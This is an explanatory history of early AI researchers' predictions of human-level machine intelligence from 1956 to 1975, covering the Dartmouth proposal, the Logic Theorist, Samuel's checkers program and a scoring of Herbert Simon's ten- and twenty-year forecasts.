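# Early AI pioneers' predictions of imminent human-level machine intelligence, 1956 to 1975

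## Artificial intelligence research from 1955 to 1975

Artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem or playing a decent game of chess. The field got its name from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Over the next twenty years, several of its founders predicted that machines would match the human intellect within years or decades, but no such machine had appeared by the dates they gave.

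Seven people are central to this history. Herbert Simon was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh who studied how people and organizations make decisions. Allen Newell, his closest collaborator, had left graduate study in mathematics at Princeton to join the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. Marvin Minsky led the AI group at MIT. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", founded the laboratory at Stanford. Claude Shannon, the mathematician behind information theory, published an analysis in 1950 of how a computer could play chess. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and cryptologist. Donald Michie ran Britain's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. The optimism came from leaders of the field. Minsky, Simon, Newell and McCarthy were all among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest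 honor in computing.

### Computers, symbols and search

The early AI researchers' computers were slow and had little memory. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes the JOHNNIAC, the RAND machine that ran their first programs. It carried out about 15,000 operations a second, and its fast memory held 4,096 words of 40 bits each, or some 20 kilobytes, roughly ten pages of plain text. People used such machines for arithmetic. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that no programming language of the time supported work with symbols, so Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, a RAND programmer, had to build their own.

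In symbolic AI, a program works on explicit symbols by following rules that people have written. Symbols are useful because most of what people reason about isn't numbers. The letter p can stand for a sentence, and a 1 at a certain place in memory can stand for a game piece on a certain square. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that all four of the Turing Award winners favored symbols over a rival approach, which trained networks of simulated neurons.

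Many of the symbolic programs worked by search. In a toy game, White might have two possible moves, A and B, and Black two possible replies to each. A search tree shows the starting position as a dot, White's moves as two branches, and Black's replies as two smaller branches at the end of each, making four tips. Each tip has a score for how good it is for White: 9 and 2 after A, 5 and 4 after B. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 4. White should therefore play B, even though the highest score, 9, comes after A.

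Working scores back up a tree in this way is called minimax. In any serious game, nobody can follow the branches to the end. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, credits Shannon and the British mathematician Alan Turing with independently reaching the same practical answer, which was to look ahead as far as possible, estimate scores for the positions there, and work back from those.

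A search tree quickly becomes too large to examine in full. Two choices a turn for two turns give four tips, but ten choices a turn for ten turns give ten billion. The JOHNNIAC would have needed more than a week to get through them even at one operation per tip, far fewer than the task would really have required. Twenty turns would have taken it some 200 million years. Researchers came to call this growth the combinatorial explosion. They tried to get around it with heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb to decide which branches to follow and which to skip. A chess program might look at captures first, for instance. However, a rule of thumb can discard the branch that holds the answer.

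### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to find proofs in elementary logic. Before it ran on a computer, Simon's wife, children and graduate students carried out its routines by hand, according to *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026). In January 1956 Simon told a class, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The program did not produce its first proof on the JOHNNIAC computer until that August.

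The Logic Theorist tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems in the book's second chapter are about as hard as high-school geometry problems. Each proof is a sequence of statements, and each statement is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or follows from previous lines by a rule of logic. There are far too many such sequences to try them all, so the program worked backward from the statement it had to prove.

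The program first tried substitution, looking for a known theorem that would become the target when new expressions replaced its variables. If that failed, it tried detachment, which meant finding a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the target, and taking A as the new problem. Its last method was chaining. If the target was "a implies c" and "a implies b" was already known, "b implies c" became the new problem. If "b implies c" was known instead, the new problem was "a implies b".

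Newell and colleagues describe how their program proved "p implies p". Substitution failed. Detachment led to the new problem "prove p", which is hopeless because p could be any sentence, true or false. Chaining found the theorem "p implies (p or p)", which left only "(p or p) implies p" to prove. That is an axiom, so the proof was complete. The program used rules of thumb to decide which substitutions to skip. Before attempting one, it compared rough descriptions of the two formulas, such as how many distinct variables each contained, so it attempted only about a tenth of the theorems on its list.

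The three researchers gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order, and it proved 38 of them, or 73 percent. About half of the proofs took less than a minute. Its proof of another theorem, number 2.85, was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's, and Russell "responded with delight" when he saw it.

Newell and colleagues judged the Logic Theorist against brute force. The main exhaustive method they could devise would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes. Such a result could have made people confident, but the same experiments also revealed limits. Proof times rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step. Success also depended on a helpful order of problems. The program proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but could not prove it without them.

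In May 1956 Newell and Simon suggested, based on their hand simulations, that the Logic Theorist would prove the theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. It proved only 38 of the 52. The result is solid, because Moews and Shrager later repaired the 1956 program listing, which probably no machine had ever run, and their copy proved 40 of the same 52 theorems.

### The General Problem Solver

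The Logic Theorist handled only logic. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a program that kept its problem-solving procedure separate from the description of any particular problem so that the same procedure could be used for many tasks.

The procedure was means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon had seen people use when they talked aloud while solving logic problems. Laird and Rosenbloom explain it with a trip from an office in Pittsburgh to another in Menlo Park, California. The first step is to compare where you are with where you want to be and find the most important difference, in this case more than 2,000 miles. The second is to choose the action that best reduces that difference, which is taking a plane. The third is to carry out the action or, if you can't, to treat whatever prevents it as a new problem. The traveler has to get to the airport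 and buy a ticket before boarding, so each of these becomes a problem, and the procedure returns to the first step for each.

The General Problem Solver handled a variety of problems in this way, and the method became standard in later planning programs. But the program was less general than intended, because a programmer first had to set up every problem and decide which facts were relevant. In the travel example, the programmer has already decided that the ticket matters and the color of the office carpet doesn't. Laird and Rosenbloom regard that choice, which the program did not make, as a key insight in solving any problem.

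### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that after 8 to 10 hours of machine play, a computer could play better than the person who had programmed it.

At its core, Samuel's checkers program used the same look-ahead and minimax as the toy game above. It could not explore the whole game, which Samuel estimated would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and take 10²¹ centuries even at three billion choices a second. Instead, it normally looked at least three moves ahead, and never more than 20, within about 30 seconds of computing per move. The IBM 704 took about four milliseconds to make a move and score the result, so the program could score fewer than 8,000 positions in that time. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the balance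 of pieces and how freely each side could move.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions with their computed scores. When a stored position came up at the end of a later three-move search, its score already reflected a further three moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. In what Samuel called generalization, the program played against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. After 28 games the program was, by Samuel's account, approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", though its learning was erratic and it still could not win a certain ending with two kings against one.

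Michie judged that Samuel's checkers program eventually reached the strength of a good county player. He thought a program that outplayed its own author helped to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in", which seems fair. Samuel went further, concluding that the principles were, "of course, applicable to many other situations", but the 1959 experiments did not test that. Progress within checkers was also slow. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a greatly improved program that was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

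### From confidence to doubt

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) places the peak of enthusiasm between 1956 and 1973. Early successes attracted funding, and the National Academies note that most of the American money came from the Defense Department. Doubts grew from the mid-1960s. In 1966 a government-sponsored committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and American funding for translation projects dried up. In 1973 the British government ended support at all but two universities on the basis of a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use. After that, few experts spoke of matching the human mind as a medium-term prospect. The field did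 not shrink, however. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

### What counts as a forecast

In this report, *human-level machine intelligence* means a machine able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. A 1972 poll of computer scientists used a close equivalent, intelligence at "adult human level". A program that plays championship chess is much narrower and can arrive decades earlier.

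A *timeline forecast* is a claim that a stated capability will exist by or around a stated date. "Machines will think one day" doesn't qualify because it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong. The *lead time* is the number of years from when a forecast is made to the date it gives, so a forecast made in 1960 for 1980 has a lead time of twenty years.

Muehlhauser examined the old forecasts because he and his colleagues had encountered the argument that AI has been over-hyped repeatedly, so we should expect today's projections to be too optimistic as well. Another interpretation is that the founders had a handful of striking programs but no measured trend leading from them to a human mind, and their failure may show only what happens when people forecast without such a trend. How much the failed forecasts should lower our confidence in current ones, if at all, depends on which interpretation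 is right.

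## What the Dartmouth proposal promised for the summer of 1956

Popular accounts sometimes treat the 1955 Dartmouth proposal as the first of the failed forecasts. Whether it belongs among them depends on what kind of claim it made.

A conjecture is a claim that something can be done, with no date attached. A plan is a claim that certain people will reach a goal if they take certain steps. A timeline forecast gives a capability and a date. Suppose some engineers want a railway tunnel under a mountain. "Nothing in the rock rules out a tunnel" is a conjecture, and only an insurmountable obstacle would refute it. "Ten of us could make a good start if we dig together all summer" is a plan, which fails if they dig all summer and get nowhere. "Trains will run under the mountain before the end of 1960" is a timeline forecast, which fails if 1960 ends without trains, whether or not anyone dug.

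### The opening paragraph

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 toward a two-month study by ten men. Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer.

Near the start of the Dartmouth proposal, the organizers conjectured that people could "in principle" describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Because of the words "in principle", the conjecture sets no time limit, and it could be true even if producing the description took 500 years.

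"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" said the group would try to get machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. These goals come close to describing human-level machine intelligence, which may be why some readers remember them as a promise, but the group could attempt them without expecting to finish.

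Only the paragraph's last sentence sets a date. The organizers thought that the right people, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. The deadline was about a year away. An advance on abstraction, with none on language, would have been enough to fulfill the plan. The plan also depended on the group actually working together.

So the proposal did not promise human-level intelligence by the autumn. Yet an article on the International Science Council's website describes the Dartmouth scientists as "convinced they could solve the problem of machine intelligence in a single summer", and quotes Simon's and Minsky's later forecasts as further cases of the same overconfidence. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the record, because such a promise would be the worst miss in the history of the field.

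In his research statement, Minsky hoped to have "a model of such a machine fairly close to the stage of programming" by summer 1956, meaning a design that someone could soon start to program. The machine was a learning device that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. Minsky called his ideas on how to do this "very tentative". Hertog (2026), writing in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, mistakenly attributes the quotation to McCarthy and uses it as evidence that McCarthy was bullish about building a thinking machine.

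### What the organizers expected from each topic

The proposal lists seven topics without naming a result expected from any of them by the end of the summer.

| Topic | Where the work stood in 1955, according to the organizers | What they wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic computers | Speed and memory might be too small for many higher brain functions, but programming was the bigger obstacle | Nothing specific |
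| Language | An idea that nobody had formulated precisely or worked through on examples | Nothing specific |
| Neuron nets (networks of simulated nerve cells) | Partial results from several groups | More theory |
| Size of a calculation | Partial results by Shannon and McCarthy | A way to measure the complexity of calculating devices |
| Self-improvement | "Some schemes" | Further study of the schemes |
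| Abstractions | Clear definitions of some types, vaguer ones of others | A classification, and ways for machines to form abstractions from sensory data |
| Randomness and creativity | A "clearly incomplete" conjecture that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some guided randomness | Nothing specific |

The theory of calculation was probably the most promising topic for a summer, since it was a mathematical question that two of the four organizers had already begun to answer. Language seems to have been the least promising. The organizers speculated that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, but they had no worked example to start from.

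McCarthy and colleagues also attached a statement by each organizer about his own work, and they were even more cautious in these statements. Shannon wanted to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and to design brain models for very simple environments before working up to harder ones. He warned that he might not be able to stay for the full two months. McCarthy hoped to devise an artificial language, as concise as English, in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself.

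Rochester had worked on and off for about five years on how a machine might show originality. He thought one could reasonably either find out how the brain does it and copy that, or pick some problems that need originality and try to write a program for them. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually, but that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take". Rochester declined to give a timeline for the larger goal, and none of the other organizers came closer to forecasting one.

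This restraint may not reflect what the organizers privately believed. They were applying for money, which is usually a reason to promise a lot, but a doubtful funder might have made them tone things down. Robert Morison, the foundation official who met McCarthy and Shannon in June 1955, was unsure whether there would be funds for such a visionary project, according to the Wikipedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. Muehlhauser's impression from the histories he read was that some of the earliest researchers, from around 1956, thought human-level machines might need only a couple of decades of work. The organizers may have thought so too, but they didn't put it in the proposal.

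### What happened at the workshop

The foundation granted about half the money. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that it came through only in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. In hindsight, he thought they should have aimed for 1957.

Hertog counts about 20 scientists who took part over eight weeks. Some brought their families and stayed all summer, while others came for a few days or a few hours. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch stopped by just long enough to discuss his view that the brain is a Turing machine, the abstract model of a computer that Alan Turing devised. Ray Solomonoff, another participant, kept notes. *Directory of Box A*, an index to his papers, lists notes from seven days between July 23 and August 15, including one on Samuel and one on Minsky.

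Newell and Simon stayed for only a few days, but McCarthy called them "the stars of the show" in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006). They presented the Logic Theorist. McCarthy liked the way they stored formulas as lists but disliked the programming language they had built for the purpose. Two years later he proposed his own, Lisp.

Alex Bernstein of IBM described his unfinished chess program. In response, McCarthy came up with what is now called alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip branches of a search tree that cannot affect the choice of move, but Bernstein was unconvinced. In the toy game described earlier, a program that has already found White's move B to be worth 4 can drop move A as soon as it comes to the reply scored 2. Black would never allow White anything better than 2 after A, so the program doesn't need to look at the other reply. Unlike a rule of thumb, this method never throws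 away the right answer.

Minsky suggested a program that would prove geometry theorems using a diagram as a guide. It would not try to prove statements that were false in the diagram. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working program by 1959.

These are respectable results for a summer meeting, although most of them led to something only later and elsewhere. The workshop produced no final report. McCarthy remembered "no real joint work", because those already studying AI mostly continued with their own approaches and the others didn't take it up. He called the direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no more so than at many conferences, and thought the workshop mattered mainly because it had named the subject.

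On a generous reading, the organizers got the significant advance they expected. The Logic Theorist produced its first proof on a computer that August, and proving theorems was surely among the problems that had been reserved for humans. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had begun the program in 1955 and did the work elsewhere, so the advance did not come from the summer study. On a stricter reading, nobody tested the plan, because it required a group to work together for a summer and no group did. That reading excuses the organizers a little too easily, because anyone who draws up a plan should ask whether people will follow it.

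McCarthy was disappointed with the workshop. Fifty years later he wrote that he had hoped for "a breakthrough towards human-level AI", which is less than human-level AI itself but more than the organizers put in the proposal. He blamed the grant and, above all, the participants' attachment to their own research agendas. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) reports that he gave a different explanation at the workshop's 50th anniversary, for the field as a whole: "AI was harder than we thought". The two explanations are compatible. Separate agendas explain why the collaboration never happened, and the difficulty of the subject suggests that a better-run summer would not have brought the breakthrough either. In 2006 McCarthy still thought that such a breakthrough would take new ideas.

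### The 2014 assessment

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made the most careful study of the proposal as a prediction, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They class it as a plan that rested on expert judgement and on an unstated inference from similar cases. In their reconstruction, the organizers had often made a simple model of a complicated problem and improved it until it was useful, and intelligence looked like another problem of that sort. Computers were already doing mathematics that had once required highly skilled people, so there was no obvious reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

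Armstrong and colleagues do not find the proposal excessively optimistic. Its four organizers were as expert on AI as anyone in 1955. They had broken the problem down well and knew, for example, that trying every possible answer in turn was inefficient. But a critic at the time could have objected that the early successes of formal models might have been the easy ones. The critic could also have pointed out that the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes, so anyone who thought such machines could be intelligent had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues would have liked more humility about which parts of the problem might be hard.

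They nevertheless call the predictions "very wrong". They write that all the tasks proved much harder than the organizers had claimed and remained unfinished "even today".

This is hard to reconcile with the text. The organizers made no claim about how long any of the tasks would take, and Rochester allowed that they might take generations. Unfinished tasks in 2014 would count against the organizers only if they had promised to finish by then. They had also already shown humility by describing one idea as "clearly incomplete", another as never precisely formulated, and the results on neuron nets as partial.

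The criticism holds up only on the question of scale. Ten people working for two months add up to 20 months of one person's work. Anyone who expected that to produce substantial progress on a problem like language had probably underestimated the problem, even if they gave no date for solving it.

The proposal also made an undated claim about hardware that may be its worst error. The organizers wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" and blamed their own inability to write good enough programs. The approach that eventually worked descended from neuron nets, the third topic on their list. Mitchell attributes its success since about 2010 to huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Better training methods are arguably the kind of advance the organizers had in mind, but no program written in 1956 could have supplied the data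 or the chips.

The claim that the tasks remained undone was fair in 2014 but is now out of date. The blog Dejan AI (2026) compared the proposal with the state of AI in September 2026 and found that machines now use language, form usable concepts and solve many problems once reserved for humans. It also found that systems still fail published tests of forming abstractions from raw physical scenes, and that no machine yet designs its own successor. That last gap may be closing. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) links to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR on progress in automating AI research. According to the same post, such progress has led forecasters at the AI Futures Project to expect an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, to start in 2027.

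The organizers conjectured that someone would describe a feature of intelligence precisely and that a machine would then simulate it. Today's systems learned from data instead, and they can hold a conversation even though nobody had to write down how one works first.

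## Herbert Simon's ten-year and twenty-year forecasts

Two years after the Dartmouth proposal, Herbert Simon put dates on the kind of claim its organizers had left undated. In 1957 he made four predictions for the next ten years, and in 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People still disagree about how much he was claiming, largely because he was forecasting both capability, meaning what a machine can do, and employment, meaning what people will use it for. People may not use a machine for all the work it can do. By 1910, for example, a player piano could perform a waltz without a pianist, but hotels still hired pianists.

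### The 1957 address

Simon spoke on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to make practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. He and Newell had prepared the talk together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if someone can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it with a known and feasible computation. A problem is ill-structured if its essential variables are words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, or if its goal is vague, such as a good school system. It is also ill-structured if there is no workable procedure for computing the answer, which they thought was true of most practical problems. Operations research had so far helped production clerks more than vice-presidents, because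 vice-presidents' problems are mostly ill-structured.

Simon and Newell thought computers would soon be able to solve ill-structured problems. They believed research was revealing the rules of thumb people use to solve such problems, and that programmers could give computers the same rules. In *The Impact of Computers on Management*, Myers later quoted their promise that computers would reach "the very core of managerial activity" as an example of projecting the rapid progress of the 1950s too far ahead.

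Simon warned the audience that working examples were "still very few". His list, reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, included the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell the letter O from A, a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one that played fair checkers, and several that played rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in what Simon believed was Palestrina's counterpoint.

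Most of these tasks are quite different from the executive's. Proving a theorem or winning at checkers has an explicit goal, and counts as ill-structured only because nobody can compute the answer by brute force. Success at such tasks is therefore poor evidence about tasks with vague goals. Composing music is closer to the executive's work, but composers had already worked out the rules of counterpoint.

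Simon nevertheless said that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He ended by saying that the way was open to make the computer "coextensive with the human mind" (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, 2019). That is human-level machine intelligence or something close to it, but it isn't a timeline forecast, because "a visible future" isn't a date. Simon gave a deadline only for four narrower achievements, which he predicted by November 1967.

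Richard Bellman's rebuttal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), reached the journal in March 1958. It offered a rule for anyone who wanted honor as a prophet in his own time: "Never make negative predictions". Bellman was a mathematician at RAND, where Newell also worked, and had introduced dynamic programming, a method of breaking a long series of decisions into simpler ones. His joke had a serious point, because a pessimist who says that something will never happen can be proved wrong at any time, while an optimist can always answer "not yet" unless, like Simon, he has named a year.

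Bellman also objected to the vocabulary. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote him as calling it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without stating carefully what the words mean for a machine. Simon and Newell (1958), in their *Reply*, took him to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They wrote that they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". This made the claim bolder but no easier to check. Bellman was partly right, because although people could check whether a computer had become chess champion, nobody had said what observation would show that a machine did not think.

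### Scoring the four predictions

Simon told Stewart (1994), in *Omni Interview*, that everything he predicted except chess had happened within the ten years, allowing for a quibble over the word "most" in the prediction about psychology. But his wording had shifted since 1957.

| Subject | 1957 address | 1994 interview |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer will be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | A computer will be "chess champion of the world" |
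| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer will prove "a significant mathematical theorem" |
| Music | Critics will accept a computer's music "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | A computer will compose "music of aesthetic interest" |
| Psychology | Most theories will be programs, or "qualitative statements" about the characteristics of programs | Most theories will be programs |

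The later version no longer requires the theorem to be new and leaves out the critics, but its test for psychology is harder. The 1957 wording is the one to score, because Simon chose it before he knew the outcome.

**Chess.** Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported in Fortune that no chess program yet played much better than an advanced novice. Simon had three years left and stood by all four predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, about thirty years late. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had tuned the machine to Kasparov's style, so it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for the world championship. He wanted to wait a few more years before awarding the prize. His objection is reasonable, but a few more years would add little to a thirty-year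 delay.

Simon's excuse in 1994 was that he had expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess", which never came. More effort by programmers would surely have helped, but it could not have made computers as fast as Deep Blue by 1967. Samuel's checkers program scored about 250 positions a second on an IBM 704, while Deep Blue could examine 200 million a second, some 800,000 times as many. The games differ and the comparison is crude, but without that speed, programmers would have had to find a far more selective way to search.

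In 1997, Simon still believed that selectivity and knowledge mattered more than speed. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since its match against Kasparov the year before. If a program follows four or five moves at each turn, doubling its speed lets it look ahead only about half of one player's move further. Yet every grandmaster watching saw a change in the quality of Deep Blue's play, so Simon and Munakata credited better chess knowledge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein credit hardware, and quote one of Deep Blue's programmers as denying that it was an AI project "in any way". Both accounts may be partly right, since knowledge could explain one year's improvement in a machine that owed most of its strength to speed.

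In the 1994 interview, Simon named no theorem that fulfilled his forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new one. The Logic Theorist's short proof of theorem 2.85 doesn't count, because the theorem was already known. The best candidate from around the deadline is a lemma in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, that researchers obtained with an interactive program called SAM and published in 1969. It answered an open question, but a person guided the program, and few mathematicians would call the result important.

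Later candidates meet more of the conditions. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map. The result was new and important, but they devised the proof themselves and used the computer to check a great many cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune found, on its own, a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, the prediction came true 29 years late.

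The AI-written proofs of 2026 require no such generosity. One of them settled VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. Under the conjecture, no method can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, although easy methods exist for its close relative, the determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs in November, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

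A strict judge could object that the machines proved VP ≠ VNP but did not discover it, because people had already conjectured it. A result from October 2026 answers this objection fairly well. Researchers had long assumed that nobody could substantially improve on the usual way of checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, which takes time proportional to about the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that assumption. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The exponent fell only from 2 to 1.9992, but the model had established the opposite of what the field assumed. On the strict reading, the prediction came true by 2026, 59 years late.

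Simon's evidence for his music prediction was the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, which came from Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson's work at Illinois. He played recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what the music was, and they found it aesthetically interesting. Hiding the composer was a good precaution, but Simon had picked the judges himself, and "interesting" is a lower bar than the considerable aesthetic value he had predicted. He had also told the 1957 audience that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting", so by the test he used in 1994, the prediction had come true before he made it.

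Simon missed the deadline on the original wording, and there is no obvious date when critics in general accepted computer-composed music. One possibility is 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach. That would again be thirty years late, though the audience were not critics and the program was imitating a composer whose merit was already established.

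Gigerenzer and Goldstein count Simon's prediction that most psychological theories would be computer programs by 1967 as a failure, and they have good evidence. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was still running no simulations of thought in 1969, although its co-founder George Miller favored the approach and the center should have been quick to adopt it. Its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, but 56 of those hours went to debugging and maintenance. Simon himself told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he and his colleagues had money for computer simulation from about 1961 and tried to recruit younger psychologists in their own department, most of whom "did not become believers". If he couldn't persuade most of these colleagues, it is very unlikely that most psychological theories in the country had become programs by 1967.

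In the late 1970s, when personal computers reached their laboratories, psychologists began to commonly describe the mind as an information processor. This partly fulfilled the looser half of the prediction, the part about qualitative statements, but at least ten years late. The stricter half, in which the theories are themselves programs, is harder to defend for most of psychology at any date.

All four of Simon's predictions missed their deadlines. He was much better at predicting what computers would eventually do than when they would do it. In 1998 the philosopher Rapaport wrote to Simon because he wanted to cite the chess prediction. In their e-mail exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

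### "Any work that a man can do"

The four predictions concern particular feats, and a machine could have achieved several of them and still been useless for nearly everything else. Simon's most famous sentence is much broader. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do."

Writers often date Simon's twenty-year forecast to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The publisher's description of *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems* lists the book's three parts, two of which reprint texts from 1960: "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" and "The New Science of Management Decision". A web post, *This week in The History of AI*, places the forecast in the latter. This seems right, since Simon says in the same passage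 that he has no time to report his analysis of future occupations in detail, and he does report one in the essay on the corporation. The deadline was therefore 1980, although readers of the 1965 book might have taken it to be 1985.

Simon also predicted that people would retain their greatest comparative advantage in flexible work on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and in face-to-face services.

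Comparative advantage is the economic idea that who should do a job depends on what each worker gives up by doing it instead of another. In the essay on the corporation, Simon illustrated this with computers that are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. Suppose an executive can make one investment decision or settle one grievance in an hour, and a firm has ten executives, one computer and ten grievances waiting.

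| | Grievances settled in an hour | Investment decisions made in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Computer handles grievances, executives invest | 10 | 10 |
| Executives handle grievances, computer invests | 10 | 100 |

The firm should give the grievances to the executives, even though the computer is ten times better at them, because the computer is even better at investment decisions. The firm gives up ten investment decisions for each grievance the computer settles, but only one for each grievance an executive settles.

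Muehlhauser thinks the passage on comparative advantage makes it unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level machine intelligence at all, since people would still have an advantage in many areas. Quoting the famous sentence alone does hide Simon's expectation that people would still work in offices in 1980. But as the example shows, people can keep a comparative advantage over machines that outperform them at every task. Simon himself distinguished capability from comparative advantage, beginning the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically".

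Simon's forecast in his essay on the corporation is hard not to take literally. He wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical means to replace human beings in "any and all human functions in organizations" (quoted in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). He thought it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem solving within a decade, and he expected eyes, hands and legs to take longer. He added that being able to build such machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". Langlois, an economist, also reads the forecast as a claim about comparative rather than absolute advantage. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND paper from the year before Simon's essay, similarly argues that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between man and computer depends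 less on feasibility and more on economics.

In this sentence, Simon was therefore predicting human-level machine intelligence within twenty years. He was also predicting machines that could do physical work, since "any work" includes digging as well as thinking. The forecast failed, and Simon came close to conceding this in 1997, when he and Munakata wrote that computers were "still far behind people in performing in complex everyday environments".

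### Jobs and wages

A job that people keep may still pay badly. In the example above, the computer settles as many grievances in one hour as an executive does in ten, so no firm would pay an executive more than a tenth of the computer's hourly rent for an hour of that work. An executive could earn up to $50 an hour if the rent is $500, but only up to 50 cents if it falls to $5.

Simon had an argument that this would not happen, which the economics blog Digitopoly reconstructs from the 1965 book. He imagined an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital. If *w* is the wage, *r* the interest rate, and *a* and *b* are the labor and capital it takes to make one unit, then in equilibrium the costs add up to the price, which he set at 1:

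*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

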